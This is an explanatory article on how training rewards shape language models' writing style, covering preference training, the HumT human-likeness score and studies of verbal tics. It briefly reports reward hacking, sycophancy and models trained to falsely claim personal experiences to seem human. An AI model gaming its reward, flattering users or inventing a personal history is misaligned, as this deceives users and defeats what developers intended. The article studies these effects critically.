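# Style and Naturalness Rewards in Language Model Training

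## How language models are trained on rewards

A large language model is a program that writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it draws the next token from a probability distribution over all possible tokens. Developers first train the model to imitate text. Most then train it further with rewards, which are numerical scores for its responses, so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Part of a reward may depend on whether the response is correct or useful. A style reward is any part that depends on the wording instead, and a human-likeness reward is a style reward that is higher the more a response resembles text written by people.

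Developers use style rewards to give a model a particular voice, such as a natural, warm or plain one. But every stage of training shapes the model's voice, including those where nobody scores style. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides post-training, which follows the initial training on raw text, into supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards.

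### Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning

In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, most of it from the web. This produces a base model, which has been trained on nearly every register in which people write, with nothing to make it settle on one. Lambert gives the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was" to Llama 3.1 405B Base, a model from Meta. It supplies George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, a deadline in a gambling law and calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI built by post-training a Llama 3.1 model, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops. Both models produced the fact, and post-training mostly added a manner of answering.

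A model's manner first appears during supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect prompts with example responses and train the model to reproduce the responses token by token. The loss function is the same as in pretraining, except that it excludes the prompt tokens. It treats words that convey facts and words that convey tone the same way, so the model learns the style of the examples along with their content. A few thousand examples are enough to change a model's manner substantially.

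It therefore matters who wrote the examples. OpenAI's InstructGPT, the 2022 model that set the pattern for later training methods, used about 10,000 examples, mostly written by people. Tülu 3 used about a million, mostly written by other language models, including GPT-4o. A model trained this way learns to write partly from the prose of earlier models.

Fine-tuning on human examples can also exaggerate the surface habits of human writers. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) describes a model fine-tuned on essay feedback written by people. Questions appeared in 27% of the human comments and 41.5% of the model's. The model also used fewer distinct words, even after the analysis controlled for length, and repeated three-word phrases three to four times as often. The dataset was small and the model trained on it twice, which may have strengthened the effect.

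### Preference training

SFT gives the model only responses to copy, while preference training also gives it responses to avoid. Annotators compare two responses to the same prompt and record which is better. These records are called preference data. The annotator can also be an LLM judge, a general language model prompted to compare responses. The preferred response may still be incorrect, since it only has to be better than the other one.

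Developers then usually train a reward model on these records. This is typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single score for a whole response. The link between scores and choices comes from the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons. If responses A and B have rewards $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a judge prefers A is the logistic function $\sigma$ of the difference:

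$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If response A scores 2.4 and response B scores 1.4, the model predicts that judges pick A about 73% of the time, because the difference is 1 and $\sigma(1) = 1/(1 + e^{-1}) \approx 0.73$. A difference of 0 gives 50% and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Adding ten to every score changes no prediction, because only differences matter. Training adjusts the reward model to minimize $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$, which is 0.31 when the chosen response scores 1 higher than the rejected one and 1.31 when it scores 1 lower.

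Preference data records which response an annotator chose, but not why. If one annotator chooses a response for its accurate date and another chooses one for its friendly opening, they produce the same kind of label, and the reward model has to fit both with one number. As a result, style becomes part of the reward without anyone deciding to reward it.

Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, examined whether preference training could explain why language models overuse words like "delve" and "intricate". Working with Meta's Llama, they devised a procedure for finding words whose overuse might come from this training. They then imitated the labelling process with human participants, who systematically preferred versions of a text that included certain words. Because the study did not use a developer's actual labelling data, it shows that annotators'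 preferences could cause the overuse, but not how much of it they did cause. Juzek and Ward also point out that data labellers and model users may expect different vocabulary.

### From scores to a changed model

The model being trained is called the policy, meaning a rule for producing responses to prompts. In the classic method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. The scores only approximate what people want, so a policy optimized too far for them ends up producing repeated text, sudden switches of language or nonsense. This is one form of reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without achieving what the reward was for.

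The usual restraint is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. The policy $\pi$ maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, most often the SFT model. In practice the program takes each response the policy has written and subtracts its log-probability under the frozen copy from its log-probability under the policy. The penalty is heavy when the policy favors text that the starting model would hardly ever have written, and a larger $\beta$ makes it heavier. Lambert explains the intuition in terms of style: the starting model has one, and the developer would like to stay close to it. So the KL penalty already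 acts as a crude preservative for whatever voice SFT produced, good or bad.

The KL penalty slows the amplification of small preferences but doesn't prevent it. The optimal policy for the objective above is $\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Suppose the starting model uses two phrasings equally often, and annotators prefer the first 55% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this is a reward gap of about 0.2. With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds shift by a factor of $e^{2}$, roughly 7.4, so the optimal policy chooses the first phrasing over the second 88% of the time. Real training stops short of this optimum, and the size of the effect depends on $\beta$. But the example illustrates how a mild preference among annotators can become a verbal tic, a phrase or pattern that a model uses far more often than people do.

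*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a method, known as DPO, that aims at the same objective without a separate reward model. Rearranging the formula for $\pi^*$ expresses a response's reward as $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that is the same for every response to the prompt, so it cancels when responses are compared. Substituting this reward into the Bradley-Terry formula gives an ordinary loss on preference pairs. Training on this loss raises the probability of the chosen response compared with the rejected one, with each measured relative to the starting model. Because the loss depends only on the gap between the two, both probabilities can fall. Some researchers suspect that the lost probability goes to responses that nobody compared, but the practical effects are not well understood.

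Lambert's *Beyond "Just Style"*, an appendix to the textbook, compares two explanations of RLHF from a 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model, one written after SFT alone and the other after DPO. The SFT answer is four paragraphs of plain prose. The DPO answer presents much the same information in numbered and bulleted lists with bold labels. It is also longer, even though the developers used a version of DPO that controls for length.

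*Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) reports that post-training makes model output less like human text. It compared matched triples of a human passage, a base model's continuation and a post-trained model's continuation, with the opening, subject area, model family and length held fixed. It measured how much wording each text shares verbatim with a large reference collection of human writing, and how the text scored on software that detects AI-generated text. Comparing base and post-trained models can't by itself separate the effect of SFT from that of preference training.

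### Verifiable rewards

For some tasks, a program can compute the reward without a model of human preferences. If the task is to add up the primes below 20, a few lines of code can extract the final number from the response, compare it with 77 and return a reward of 1 or 0. For programming tasks, the code runs the model's solution against unit tests. Training on these "verifiable rewards" has driven much of the recent progress in mathematics and coding.

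A common algorithm for this stage is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Older methods train a second network, the critic, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO drops the critic and has the policy write a group of responses to one prompt. Each response then gets an advantage, its reward compared with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

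Training makes responses that score above the group mean more likely and those below it less likely. If one of four attempts is correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the correct attempt gets an advantage of about 1.73 and the others about −0.58 each. If all four are correct, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

Wording doesn't directly affect a reward based only on correctness. Training on that reward still changes the model's wording, because every token in a response shares that response's advantage. Phrases that happen to appear in correct attempts are therefore reinforced along with the reasoning.

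Dividing by the standard deviation can also make a small style reward count as much as correctness. Suppose all four attempts are correct and one of them earns an extra 0.1 for its wording. Its advantage is 1.73, the same as for the only correct answer in the previous case, even though the developer meant style to count for a tenth as much as correctness. Lambert describes the general bias, in which groups whose rewards hardly vary produce an inflated signal, and a variant called Dr. GRPO that removes the division. With Dr. GRPO, the same 0.1 bonus produces an advantage of 0.075, compared with 0.75 for the lone correct answer.

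In practice, developers interleave these stages. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model on verifiable rewards, then ran SFT on about 800,000 filtered samples, then did a final round of reinforcement learning that mixed verifiable rewards with preference reward models. In several recipes from 2026, the developer trains specialist models for different domains, then trains one student model on the student's own responses, with the specialists as teachers. Moonshot's Kimi K3 had nine specialists and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra had more than ten. In such a system, a style reward might act on only one teacher and affect the released model indirectly.

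### Why model prose lacks voice

Lambert has spent years training models like these and thinks the process works against good writing, but does not object to training for style itself. The appendix describes style as central to what RLHF delivers. It attributes the high rank of Meta's Llama 3 on Arena, a site where users vote between anonymous responses, to the model's more succinct and clever style.

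Lambert's 2025 essay *Why AI writing is mid* argues that the usual training process makes it hard for a model to develop a distinctive voice. In preference training, style competes with helpfulness, clarity and honesty, and it tends to lose because it is harder to measure. Providers tune for an average user, and averaging over people who disagree about good prose removes the quirks. Rich writing also takes longer to read, and annotators, who are often paid per item, have a reason to move on. Training instead picks up easier signals, such as length and sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy). Developers also train models not to hold strong opinions, which Lambert thinks the best writing has. Base models avoid most of these problems, but they are too unreliable to be good writers.

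Lambert adds that, for commercial reasons, no provider will give up mathematics or coding ability for slightly better prose. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, came close to confirming this in January 2026. Asked about complaints that GPT-5.2 wrote worse than the older GPT-4.5, he said "I think we just screwed that up" and explained that the company had put most of its effort into reasoning, coding and engineering (Tech Newsday, *Sam Altman admits GPT-5.2's writing quality was "screwed up" by OpenAI*, 2026).

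That supports the point about priorities but provides little evidence about averaging, annotators' pay or neutrality. Lambert's essay offers a practitioner's judgment on those, not an experiment. Max Read, who discusses the essay with approval in *Will A.I. writing ever be good?*, considers a rival explanation, that next-token prediction inevitably leads to the most familiar phrasing. He says this may be true, but nobody knows, because nobody has really tried to build a model that is great at writing. Lambert thinks someone eventually will, and that it would take an entirely new post-training process.

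Naturalness is hard to measure because it has no answer key. Correctness can often be checked automatically. For example, a program can compare a sum with the known answer as many times as training requires. In February 2025, Lambert asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish, and each wrote three stanzas about a fish swimming cheerfully round its bowl. There is no correct poem for a program to compare these with.

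## What "natural" and "human-like" can mean

To reward natural writing, developers must first decide what counts as natural. Researchers who evaluate computer-generated text have never agreed on this. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of the field's methods, cites an analysis of 165 papers that judged text on 204 named qualities. These reduced to 71 distinct criteria, and researchers had used the word "fluency" for 15 of them. Belz, Mille and Thomson (2025), in *The QCET Taxonomy of Standard Quality Criterion Names and Definitions*, warn that two experiments can report scores under the same name but measure different things.

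"Naturalness" is just as loosely defined. *Automating Text Naturalness Evaluation of NLG Systems* (2020) treats "human likeliness or naturalness" as a single criterion, but the two can differ, since people write plenty of unnatural prose, such as tax forms.

### Six targets

"Natural" and "human-like" can refer to at least six different goals. The replies below illustrate one goal each. All of them respond to someone asking a chatbot how long to hard-boil an egg, and all give the same answer, ten minutes.

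| Target | Reply |
|---|---|
| Indistinguishable from human writing | "like 10 min? 12 if its straight out of the fridge" |
| Suggests an individual speaker | "I'd say ten minutes, but then I like mine really firm." |
| Warm | "Good for you for learning this! Ten minutes will do it, and don't worry if one cracks." |
| Easy to read | "Boil it for ten minutes." |
| Good by a skilled writer's standards | "Ten minutes. At six the yolk still runs, and by fifteen it has a green rim and smells of sulphur." |
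| Faithful to a specified voice (here, a butler's) | "Ten minutes, madam, reckoned from the moment the water boils." |

Rewarding any one of these qualities would penalize some of the others. The detail about the runny yolk improves the skilled writer's reply, but the user didn't ask about it and has to read past it. The warm reply is three times as long as the easy one.

Whether text is indistinguishable from human writing depends on which people it has to match and where they are writing. *HAL* (Hasan, Zhao and Hoque, 2026) uses 557 rounds of a Turing test in which a judge chats with a person and a machine, then picks the person. GPT-5 listed traits that seemed to give each side away, and the researchers fitted a logistic regression that predicts from 16 of them whether a speaker is human. Brief, casual replies had the largest weight in favor of "human", at +1.37, and small typos and uneven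 punctuation had +0.71. "Uses natural, idiomatic phrasing" had −0.73, so it counted as evidence of a machine. A reward built on these weights would therefore encourage typos and penalize natural phrasing. However, the regression fits all the weights jointly, which makes any single one hard to interpret, and the researchers caution that the weights are not a universal measure.

Human language also changes over time, so matching the way people wrote in 2021 is a different task from matching the way they write now. Axios' *AI is changing how we write and speak* (2026) describes a Max Planck Institute study of 740,249 hours of content, which found that words ChatGPT uses especially often, such as "delve" and "meticulous", are becoming more common in everyday conversation.

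Ease of reading is about how much work the reader has to do, and a text can be easy to read but sound entirely mechanical. Current models fall short here too. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026) found that they overuse constructions known to be hard to process.

Fidelity to a specified voice doesn't require sounding human, since a developer may specify the voice of a ship's computer. The voice can also be a particular person's. The writing tool Spiral is meant to write in its user's own style instead of with the underlying model's "generic politeness", according to its general manager in Every's *The Science of Why AI Still Can't Write Like You*. When no voice is specified, a model writes in a recognizable default voice, not a neutral one. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier that identified which of five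 chatbots had written a text with 97.1% accuracy. Models can still adopt other voices when prompted, as *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) notes.

### HumT: a score for sounding like somebody

People wrote both "I love you!" and "2 + 2 = 4", yet most readers would call the first more human-like. Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HUMT DUMT*, turn this intuition into a number called HumT, for "human-like tone". It measures whether a text sounds like something a particular person said:

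$$\text{HumT}(s) = \log \frac{P(\text{"He said } s\text{"}) + P(\text{"She said } s\text{"})}{P(\text{"It said } s\text{"})}$$

Here $s$ is the first 300 characters of the text, and $P$ is the probability that GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, assigns to the whole string. The program computes each probability 100 times and averages the results to reduce noise. A positive score means a person more likely wrote the text.

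The probabilities in this example, which uses two of the egg replies, are invented and share the same tiny unit. If "I'd say ten minutes, but then I like mine really firm" has a probability of 6 after "He said", 4 after "She said" and 5 after "It said", its HumT is $\ln(10/5) \approx 0.69$. If the values for "Boil it for ten minutes" are 2, 1 and 4, its HumT is $\ln(3/4) \approx -0.29$. The unit cancels because HumT uses a ratio of probabilities for the same text. For the same reason, a rare word has little effect on the score unless people are more likely than things to say it.

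$P$ covers the opening words as well as the text. "He said" is a more common opening than "It said", which adds the same constant to every score. The constant shifts the zero point but doesn't affect comparisons between texts.

Cheng and colleagues replace the opening phrases to get a family of related scores, which they call SocioT. For social closeness, the program compares phrases like "My friend said" with "The stranger said". For warmth, it compares speakers such as a friend or mentor with an enemy or dictator. For femininity, it compares "She said" with "He said", and for status, it compares verbs like "commanded" with verbs like "pleaded".

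Four annotators each labelled 600 texts, half model outputs and half web pages, to check whether the scores match what readers perceive. For HumT, they judged whether a text seemed to come from a human-like source. They agreed substantially on human-like tone and social closeness, moderately on warmth and gender, and least on status. Texts that the majority labelled human-like had significantly higher HumT scores, and the sign of the score tended to match the label. The annotators were students who knew the project and worked on related research, so people unfamiliar with it might agree less.

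HumT measures how much a text sounds like a person talking, regardless of whether a person wrote it. Human answers scored higher than model answers to the same prompts, but model answers scored higher than ordinary web text, much of which people wrote. For example, a chatbot reply that opens with "I'd be happy to help!" sounds more like a person talking than an encyclopedia article does.

Among model outputs, HumT correlated at 0.87 with social closeness, −0.80 with status, 0.47 with femininity and 0.45 with warmth. Cheng and colleagues worry that human-like chatbots therefore reinforce a stereotype by sounding both feminine and subservient. Some of the correlation may come from the method, since GPT-2 produces all the scores, and HumT and the femininity score both use the phrases "He said" and "She said". The correlation with warmth means that the two scores share only about a fifth of their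 variance, so they are distinct targets, and a model can sound like an individual without sounding kind.

### Do users want it?

Cheng and colleagues analyzed more than 400,000 examples from five preference datasets, three made for training models and two drawn from people's use of chatbots. In all five, the preferred responses had lower average HumT scores, meaning they were less human-like, than the rejected responses to the same prompts. This is evidence against what developers often assume, that users like human-like replies.

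The differences were small. The largest was in PRISM, a collection of preferences from 1,500 people in 75 countries, where preferred responses averaged 0.04 and the others 0.08. These scores are logarithms, so the preferred responses were about 4% less human-like. The gap did not vary significantly with users' race, gender, age or familiarity with language models. For greetings, preferred responses instead scored about 3% higher, but that difference was not statistically significant.

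Responses to the same prompt can still differ in quality. In one example, a user asks how to make some code asynchronous. The rejected response offers to help, and the preferred one explains how to do it. The offer sounds more human, but it may have been rejected because it was less useful. A fairer test would change only the tone.

DumT, the paper's second method, comes closer to that. It reduces human-like tone using DPO, which trains a model directly on preference pairs. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B on 500 pairs selected so that the preferred response also had the lower HumT score. As a control, they trained another copy on 500 pairs chosen without regard to HumT. DumT's outputs scored lower on HumT than those of both the original model and the control.

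People then compared DumT with the original model on 500 prompts where DumT's reply was noticeably less human-like. They preferred DumT on 40% and the original on 36%, which was not a significant difference. Those who chose DumT called it less wordy or disliked an AI saying it was sorry when it can't feel anything, while those who chose the original found it friendlier. So the replies could be made less human-like without a measurable drop in user preference, but this doesn't show that users wanted the change.

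DumT also raised the overall score on RewardBench, a test of whether a model ranks the better of two responses higher, from 0.65 to 0.70. The control reached 0.68, so most of the gain came from preference training in general. Results varied widely between parts of the benchmark. The score fell from 0.91 to 0.12 on one set of easy chat questions and rose from 0.54 to 0.81 on a set of mathematics problems. In the mathematics set, the word "I" appears in 94% of the wrong answers and almost none of the right ones, so a model can do well there by ranking responses that contain "I" lower. Cheng and colleagues describe this as a flaw in the benchmark.

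### Does the result hold for newer models?

The preference data predate the models of 2025 and 2026. Many of the rejected responses came from weak systems whose human-like remarks were mistakes, such as one that gave its age as 30. Newer models can chat and still answer the question, and they also behave more socially. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1 rate 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 on how much they seek a relationship with the user. Scores rose by almost a point a year on a ten-point scale.

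The same researchers ran the best available test of how users respond to this. They found a direction in the internal activations of Llama 3.1 70B that corresponds to relationship-seeking behavior, such as humor, simulated emotion and claims of lived experience. By adding or subtracting this direction, they could set the behavior anywhere on a scale from −1 to +1. They assigned 2,028 British adults to different settings and had them talk to the model every weekday for four weeks.

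On 100-point scales, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 7.4 points more engaging and 5.4 points more likeable than the relationship-avoiding ones, but no more helpful. Engagement peaked at a relationship-seeking level of about +0.5 and was lower at the maximum. The median model released in 2025 was at about +0.28.

This contradicts any general rule that users prefer less human-like replies, but it fits a narrower reading of the HumT result. Someone who compares two answers to a request mostly judges helpfulness, and a human-like tone doesn't make an answer more helpful and may make it longer. Someone who rates a daily conversation partner also cares about companionship. The comparison is imperfect because relationship-seeking covers more than tone, and a model can score high on HumT without any relationship-seeking behavior.

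The HumT result has other limits. All its data are in English, and preferences for human-likeness differ between countries. Later work has used HumT for other purposes, such as scoring how language models word their moral judgments (*Implicit Humanization in Everyday LLM Moral Judgments*, 2026). But finding out whether users of current models still have the same preferences would require a new comparison of preferred and rejected responses.

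### Is human-likeness a proper goal?

Even if users do like it, there is a dispute over whether developers should train for it.

The argument for making models human-like is mostly about user experience. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) had 1,100 people in ten countries chat with GPT-4o for about four minutes. Afterward, 76% said they would prefer something more humanlike. In a second experiment, with 2,400 people in six countries, users sent more messages to a version with a human name, informal wording and more empathy. Some products are meant to imitate people. Hasan and colleagues mention role-play and simulated patients for healthcare training, where trainees learn little if the patient doesn't talk like a person.

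The main objection is that a model may have to lie to seem human. Çalık and Akkus (2025), in *Enhancing Human-Like Responses in Large Language Models*, used DPO to train three small models on about 11,000 synthetic examples, each with a human-like response to imitate and a formal one to avoid. In the sample they print, the preferred response falsely attributes advice to "my grandma", while the rejected one truthfully states that it comes from a language model without personal experiences. Voters picked the trained models' responses as more human-like 80% to 90% of the time, but they were not judging usefulness or honesty. The models' scores for following instructions fell by 3 to 9 points.

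Not every human-like reply is misleading. *Not What, But How* (2026) lists nine cues that make a response seem human, including personal history, emotions, personal relationships and validation of the user's feelings. A language model that describes its childhood is making a false claim, while one that writes "that sounds exhausting" is much less likely to mislead. To reward casual wording and penalize invented autobiography, a developer needs labels that distinguish the two, because a judge asked only which response is more human-like will reward both.

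Critics also fear overreliance, where users trust human-like systems more than they should, but the evidence is mixed. In a game run by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, participants entrusted no more points to the most human-like version of a chatbot than to the least human-like one. The pooled result hid differences between countries, since human-like design raised self-reported trust in Brazil and one version of it lowered trust in Japan. The chats were also short and covered harmless topics such as food, where misplaced trust does little harm. *Humanizing Machines* (2025) cites studies in which "I" and emotive language made outputs more credible, and others in which users reacted more angrily when a human-like system let them down.

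Longer use seems to have a greater effect. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, participants who had talked to relationship-seeking models for a month felt sadder when conversations ended, by 6 points out of 100, and were more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Their belief that AI systems are conscious rose by about 5 points compared with the other group, an effect that a single conversation did not have. Their emotional and social health did not improve. The experiment varied many behaviors at once, so it can't show whether casual wording alone would have any of these effects or whether the models' claims of feeling and experience caused them. It is therefore a stronger argument against rewarding human-likeness broadly than against a conversational tone. Rewarding warmth separately risks reducing accuracy.

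### One reply or a million

All the targets so far apply to a single text. Another view is that naturalness is a property of many texts taken together, because a phrase that is fine once can grate when people read it every day. The blog post *The social contract of writing* argues that a reader from ten years ago probably wouldn't find much to complain about in Claude's prose, and that the problem is how repetitive it becomes over time.

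In TWiT.tv's *Here's Why AI Sounds So Generic* (2026), presenter Mikah Sargent opened five fresh chats with GPT-6 and asked in each for a short text canceling dinner with a friend. Three of the replies contained "I need to cancel dinner tonight", and the other two were identical. The friend would receive only one of these messages and have no reason to find it odd.

The effect can occur even if a model repeats itself no more than a person does. Suppose 50 writers each have a different pet phrase, which they use in one text out of five. Someone who reads one text by each writer will probably not see any pet phrase twice. If one model writes all 50 texts and uses its own pet phrase equally often, the reader will see that phrase in about ten of them.

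A style reward normally scores one response to one prompt, so it can't detect repetition across responses. Suppose the judges are right that one opening is slightly better than any other for canceling a dinner. A policy that maximizes their score will use that opening every time, and no individual message will deserve a lower mark. To penalize the repetition, the reward would also have to depend on other responses, for instance by counting how often a phrase appears across a large batch.

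It is less clear how much of readers' irritation comes from exposure. In *LLM Voice* (2026), the software writer Martin Fowler describes losing the desire to read on, "sometimes to the point of revulsion", when a post begins to sound like a language model. His reaction could come from fatigue with familiar patterns or from dislike of finding that nobody wrote the post. Some habits are also so excessive that a reader might notice them without years of exposure. Druck (2026), in *AI Tells*, found that Claude makes "less X, more Y" comparisons 82 times as often as human writers.

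The month-long trial is the closest thing to experimental support. The relationship-seeking models scored 11 points higher than the others on engagement in the first session, but only 4 points higher by the twentieth, because participants had come to like them less and the more reserved models more. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the brief comparisons typically used in training overestimate how much people will like such behavior in the long run. However, the trial measured reactions to a model's manner, not to particular phrases.

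*The Language of AI Could Change How Humans Speak*, an essay on the site Schneier on Security, suggests that people who keep encountering a chatbot's stock phrases may learn to accept and use them, as a child picks up speech from a new companion. The spread of "delve" into conversation is consistent with this. If this spread continues, a human-likeness reward trained on new human writing will start to credit phrases that people learned from chatbots.

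## Measuring style from the text itself

A program can score some aspects of style without a human reader. HumT is one such score. Others count overused phrases, compare word frequencies, count constructions that slow readers down, or estimate whether a machine wrote the text. These scores are attractive as rewards because they take little compute and are repeatable, but a model can improve any of them without writing better, and sometimes by writing worse.

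### Counting verbal tics

To find a model's verbal tics, a program compares how often each phrase occurs in the model's text and in human text. Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025), in *Antislop*, use a simple ratio:

$$\rho(p) = \frac{f_{\text{LLM}}(p)}{f_{\text{human}}(p)}$$

Here $f$ is the frequency of the pattern $p$ in each collection, so a ratio of 1 means the model uses the pattern as often as people do. In 2,000 pieces of fiction by Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, the name "Elara" was 85,513 times as frequent as in human text, partly because people hardly ever write the name. Some models used the construction "It's not X, it's Y" only 6.3 times as often as people, though that habit is much more noticeable.

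The comparison only makes sense if the human text was written for a similar purpose. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a tic as a recurrent expression "only weakly tied to local communicative need". Repeating "malaria" in an article about malaria isn't a tic, because the subject requires the word. Wu and colleagues therefore recommend a baseline of writing with a similar purpose and audience.

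The baseline text should also predate the spread of model-written text. Pew Research Center analyzed 490,000 English-language web pages and found that em dashes roughly doubled between early 2023 and early 2026, from 5.8 to 11.2 per 10,000 words. "Not X but Y" contrasts rose from 0.9 to 2.4. Language models presumably wrote some of that text, so a recent web sample would make these patterns look more common in human writing than they are.

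Druck, chief AI officer of the digital marketing agency Graphite, and two colleagues compared articles by ten models with pre-ChatGPT human articles on the same 9,974 topics. Every model received the same prompt, which did not ask it to imitate people or avoid known tics. They counted "tells", meaning words, short phrases and patterns with gaps that a model uses at least twice as often as the human writers. They adjusted for the amount of text and left out rare patterns.

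The em dash is the best-known tell, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, hardly uses it. Franzen (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human*, reports 2.92 em dashes per 1,000 words for the previous model, Opus 5, and 0.015 for Opus 5.5. The newer model's rate is about one in 67,000 words, far lower than the human writers' rate. But the total number of tells fell only from 2,666 to 2,548. Opus 5.5 writes "this matters" 116 times as often as people do and "looking ahead the" 40 times as often. Some phrases became more common, including "can help you", which Opus 5.5 uses eight times as often as Opus 5.

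OpenAI's models show the same turnover. According to Druck, GPT-6 Astra has around 3,700 tells, slightly more than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and only 45% of the tells found in either model appear in both. Astra uses a set of well-known tells 29% less often than people do, but it describes what things are not at 12 times the human rate. Druck suspects that developers target the well-known tells, though the analysis can't establish what happened in training.

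These totals depend on the threshold of twice the human rate, and they come from a single prompt, so a different prompt would probably produce a somewhat different list. They still show the weakness of a reward that penalizes a fixed list of phrases. A model can replace "It's not a comedy, it's a tragedy" with "It's a tragedy rather than a comedy" and keep the same habit in different words. A fixed list will also miss new habits, such as the references to goblins that appeared in GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5.

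Suppressing tics can also damage the writing. Paech and colleagues tried several ways of removing up to 8,000 patterns from Gemma's output and had GPT-5 grade the quality. The crudest method blocks the first token of each pattern, so a ban on "catatonic" can also block every other word that begins with the token "cat". This method reduced quality to 28 out of 100. DPO removed 80% to 82% of the patterns and lowered quality by 6 to 15 points. A gentler training method, which adjusts one token at a time and holds the rest of the vocabulary in place, removed 83% to 92% and kept quality within 1% of the original. DPO and the gentler method have similar tic counts, so anyone using the count as a reward needs to check quality separately.

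### Matching the human rate

People use most of these phrases too, so the right number is rarely zero. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (Boggia, 2026) makes this case for the "not X but Y" figure. Its classical name is epanorthosis, which means correcting what you have just said, as in "This is not a course. It is a journey of transformation." Cicero used it against Catiline, and essayists use it to rule out a misreading.

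Boggia's Epanorthosis Index divides a model's rate of epanorthosis in a genre by the human rate in that genre, so the target is 1. A program counted three forms of this figure of speech in text written by people and by three sizes of Claude. The rates below are per 10,000 words.

| Genre | Human | Claude | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oratory | 14.9 | 33.5 | 2.2 |
| Academic abstracts | 3.6 | 7.8 | 2.2 |
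| Argumentative essays | 17.2 | 22.0 | 1.3 |
| Encyclopedia articles | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Journalism | 2.4 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| Fiction | 7.5 | 4.1 | 0.5 |
| Informal questions and answers | 8.2 | 1.3 | 0.2 |

Claude overused the figure in speeches and underused it in informal answers, where people often qualify what they say. A single average over all genres would hide this difference. Boggia suggests summarizing a model's error as the average of $|\log \text{EI}|$, which treats half the human rate and twice the human rate as equally wrong. By this measure, the shortfall in informal answers (about 1.8) is a larger error than the excess in speeches (about 0.8).

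The evidence is weak, as Boggia acknowledges. Only the results for oratory and informal answers reached the usual threshold for significance, and neither would remain significant after correcting for testing seven genres. The human speeches include some by Jefferson and Lincoln, and the argumentative baseline is John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*, so the age of the texts may explain part of the difference. The detector is also unreliable. In a test on Italian text, 82% of its detections in model output were genuine but only 17% of those in human writing, because people use the same words for ordinary contrasts. If the English version makes similar mistakes, it overstates the human rate and therefore understates the models' overuse.

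Even with a perfect detector, an index of 1 would only mean that the figure appears at the human rate, and a speech could reach that rate with corrections that don't actually correct anything.

### Distances between distributions

Counting tics requires choosing which phrases to count. Measuring the distance between the distributions of two text collections avoids that choice by comparing everything at once. The simplest such measure is word-distribution divergence, which Graphite also reports. A program calculates each word's share of each collection, then combines the differences between the two sets of shares into one number, which is zero if the shares are identical.

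By this measure, Opus 5.5 scored 0.052 against the human articles, 19% lower than Opus 5 at 0.064. GPT-6 Astra scored 0.109, up from 0.101 for GPT-5.6 Sol. So Claude's word choice moved closer to the human sample, while GPT's moved further away. Claude could improve on this measure and still have 2,548 tells because common words dominate the score. For example, a model can pair the ordinary words "this" and "matters" 116 times too often without much effect on either word's share of the text.

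Total variation distance is a standard way to compare two distributions $P$ and $Q$:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_w |P(w) - Q(w)|$$

Suppose people introduce a contrast with "but" 60% of the time, "however" 30% and "yet" 10%, while a model uses them 30%, 30% and 40%. The differences are 0.3, 0 and 0.3, so the distance, which is half their sum, is 0.3. The model would have to change 30% of its choices to match people. The distance also limits how well anyone can guess from a single word whether a person or the model wrote it. If both are equally likely, the best possible guesser is right $(1 + 0.3)/2 = 65\%$ of the time.

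Total variation works for single words but breaks down for whole texts. Two samples of long articles will almost never contain the same article twice, so the distance between the samples is 1, the maximum, even if people wrote both. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) gets round this by using a kernel, a function $k$ that scores how similar two texts are:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]$$

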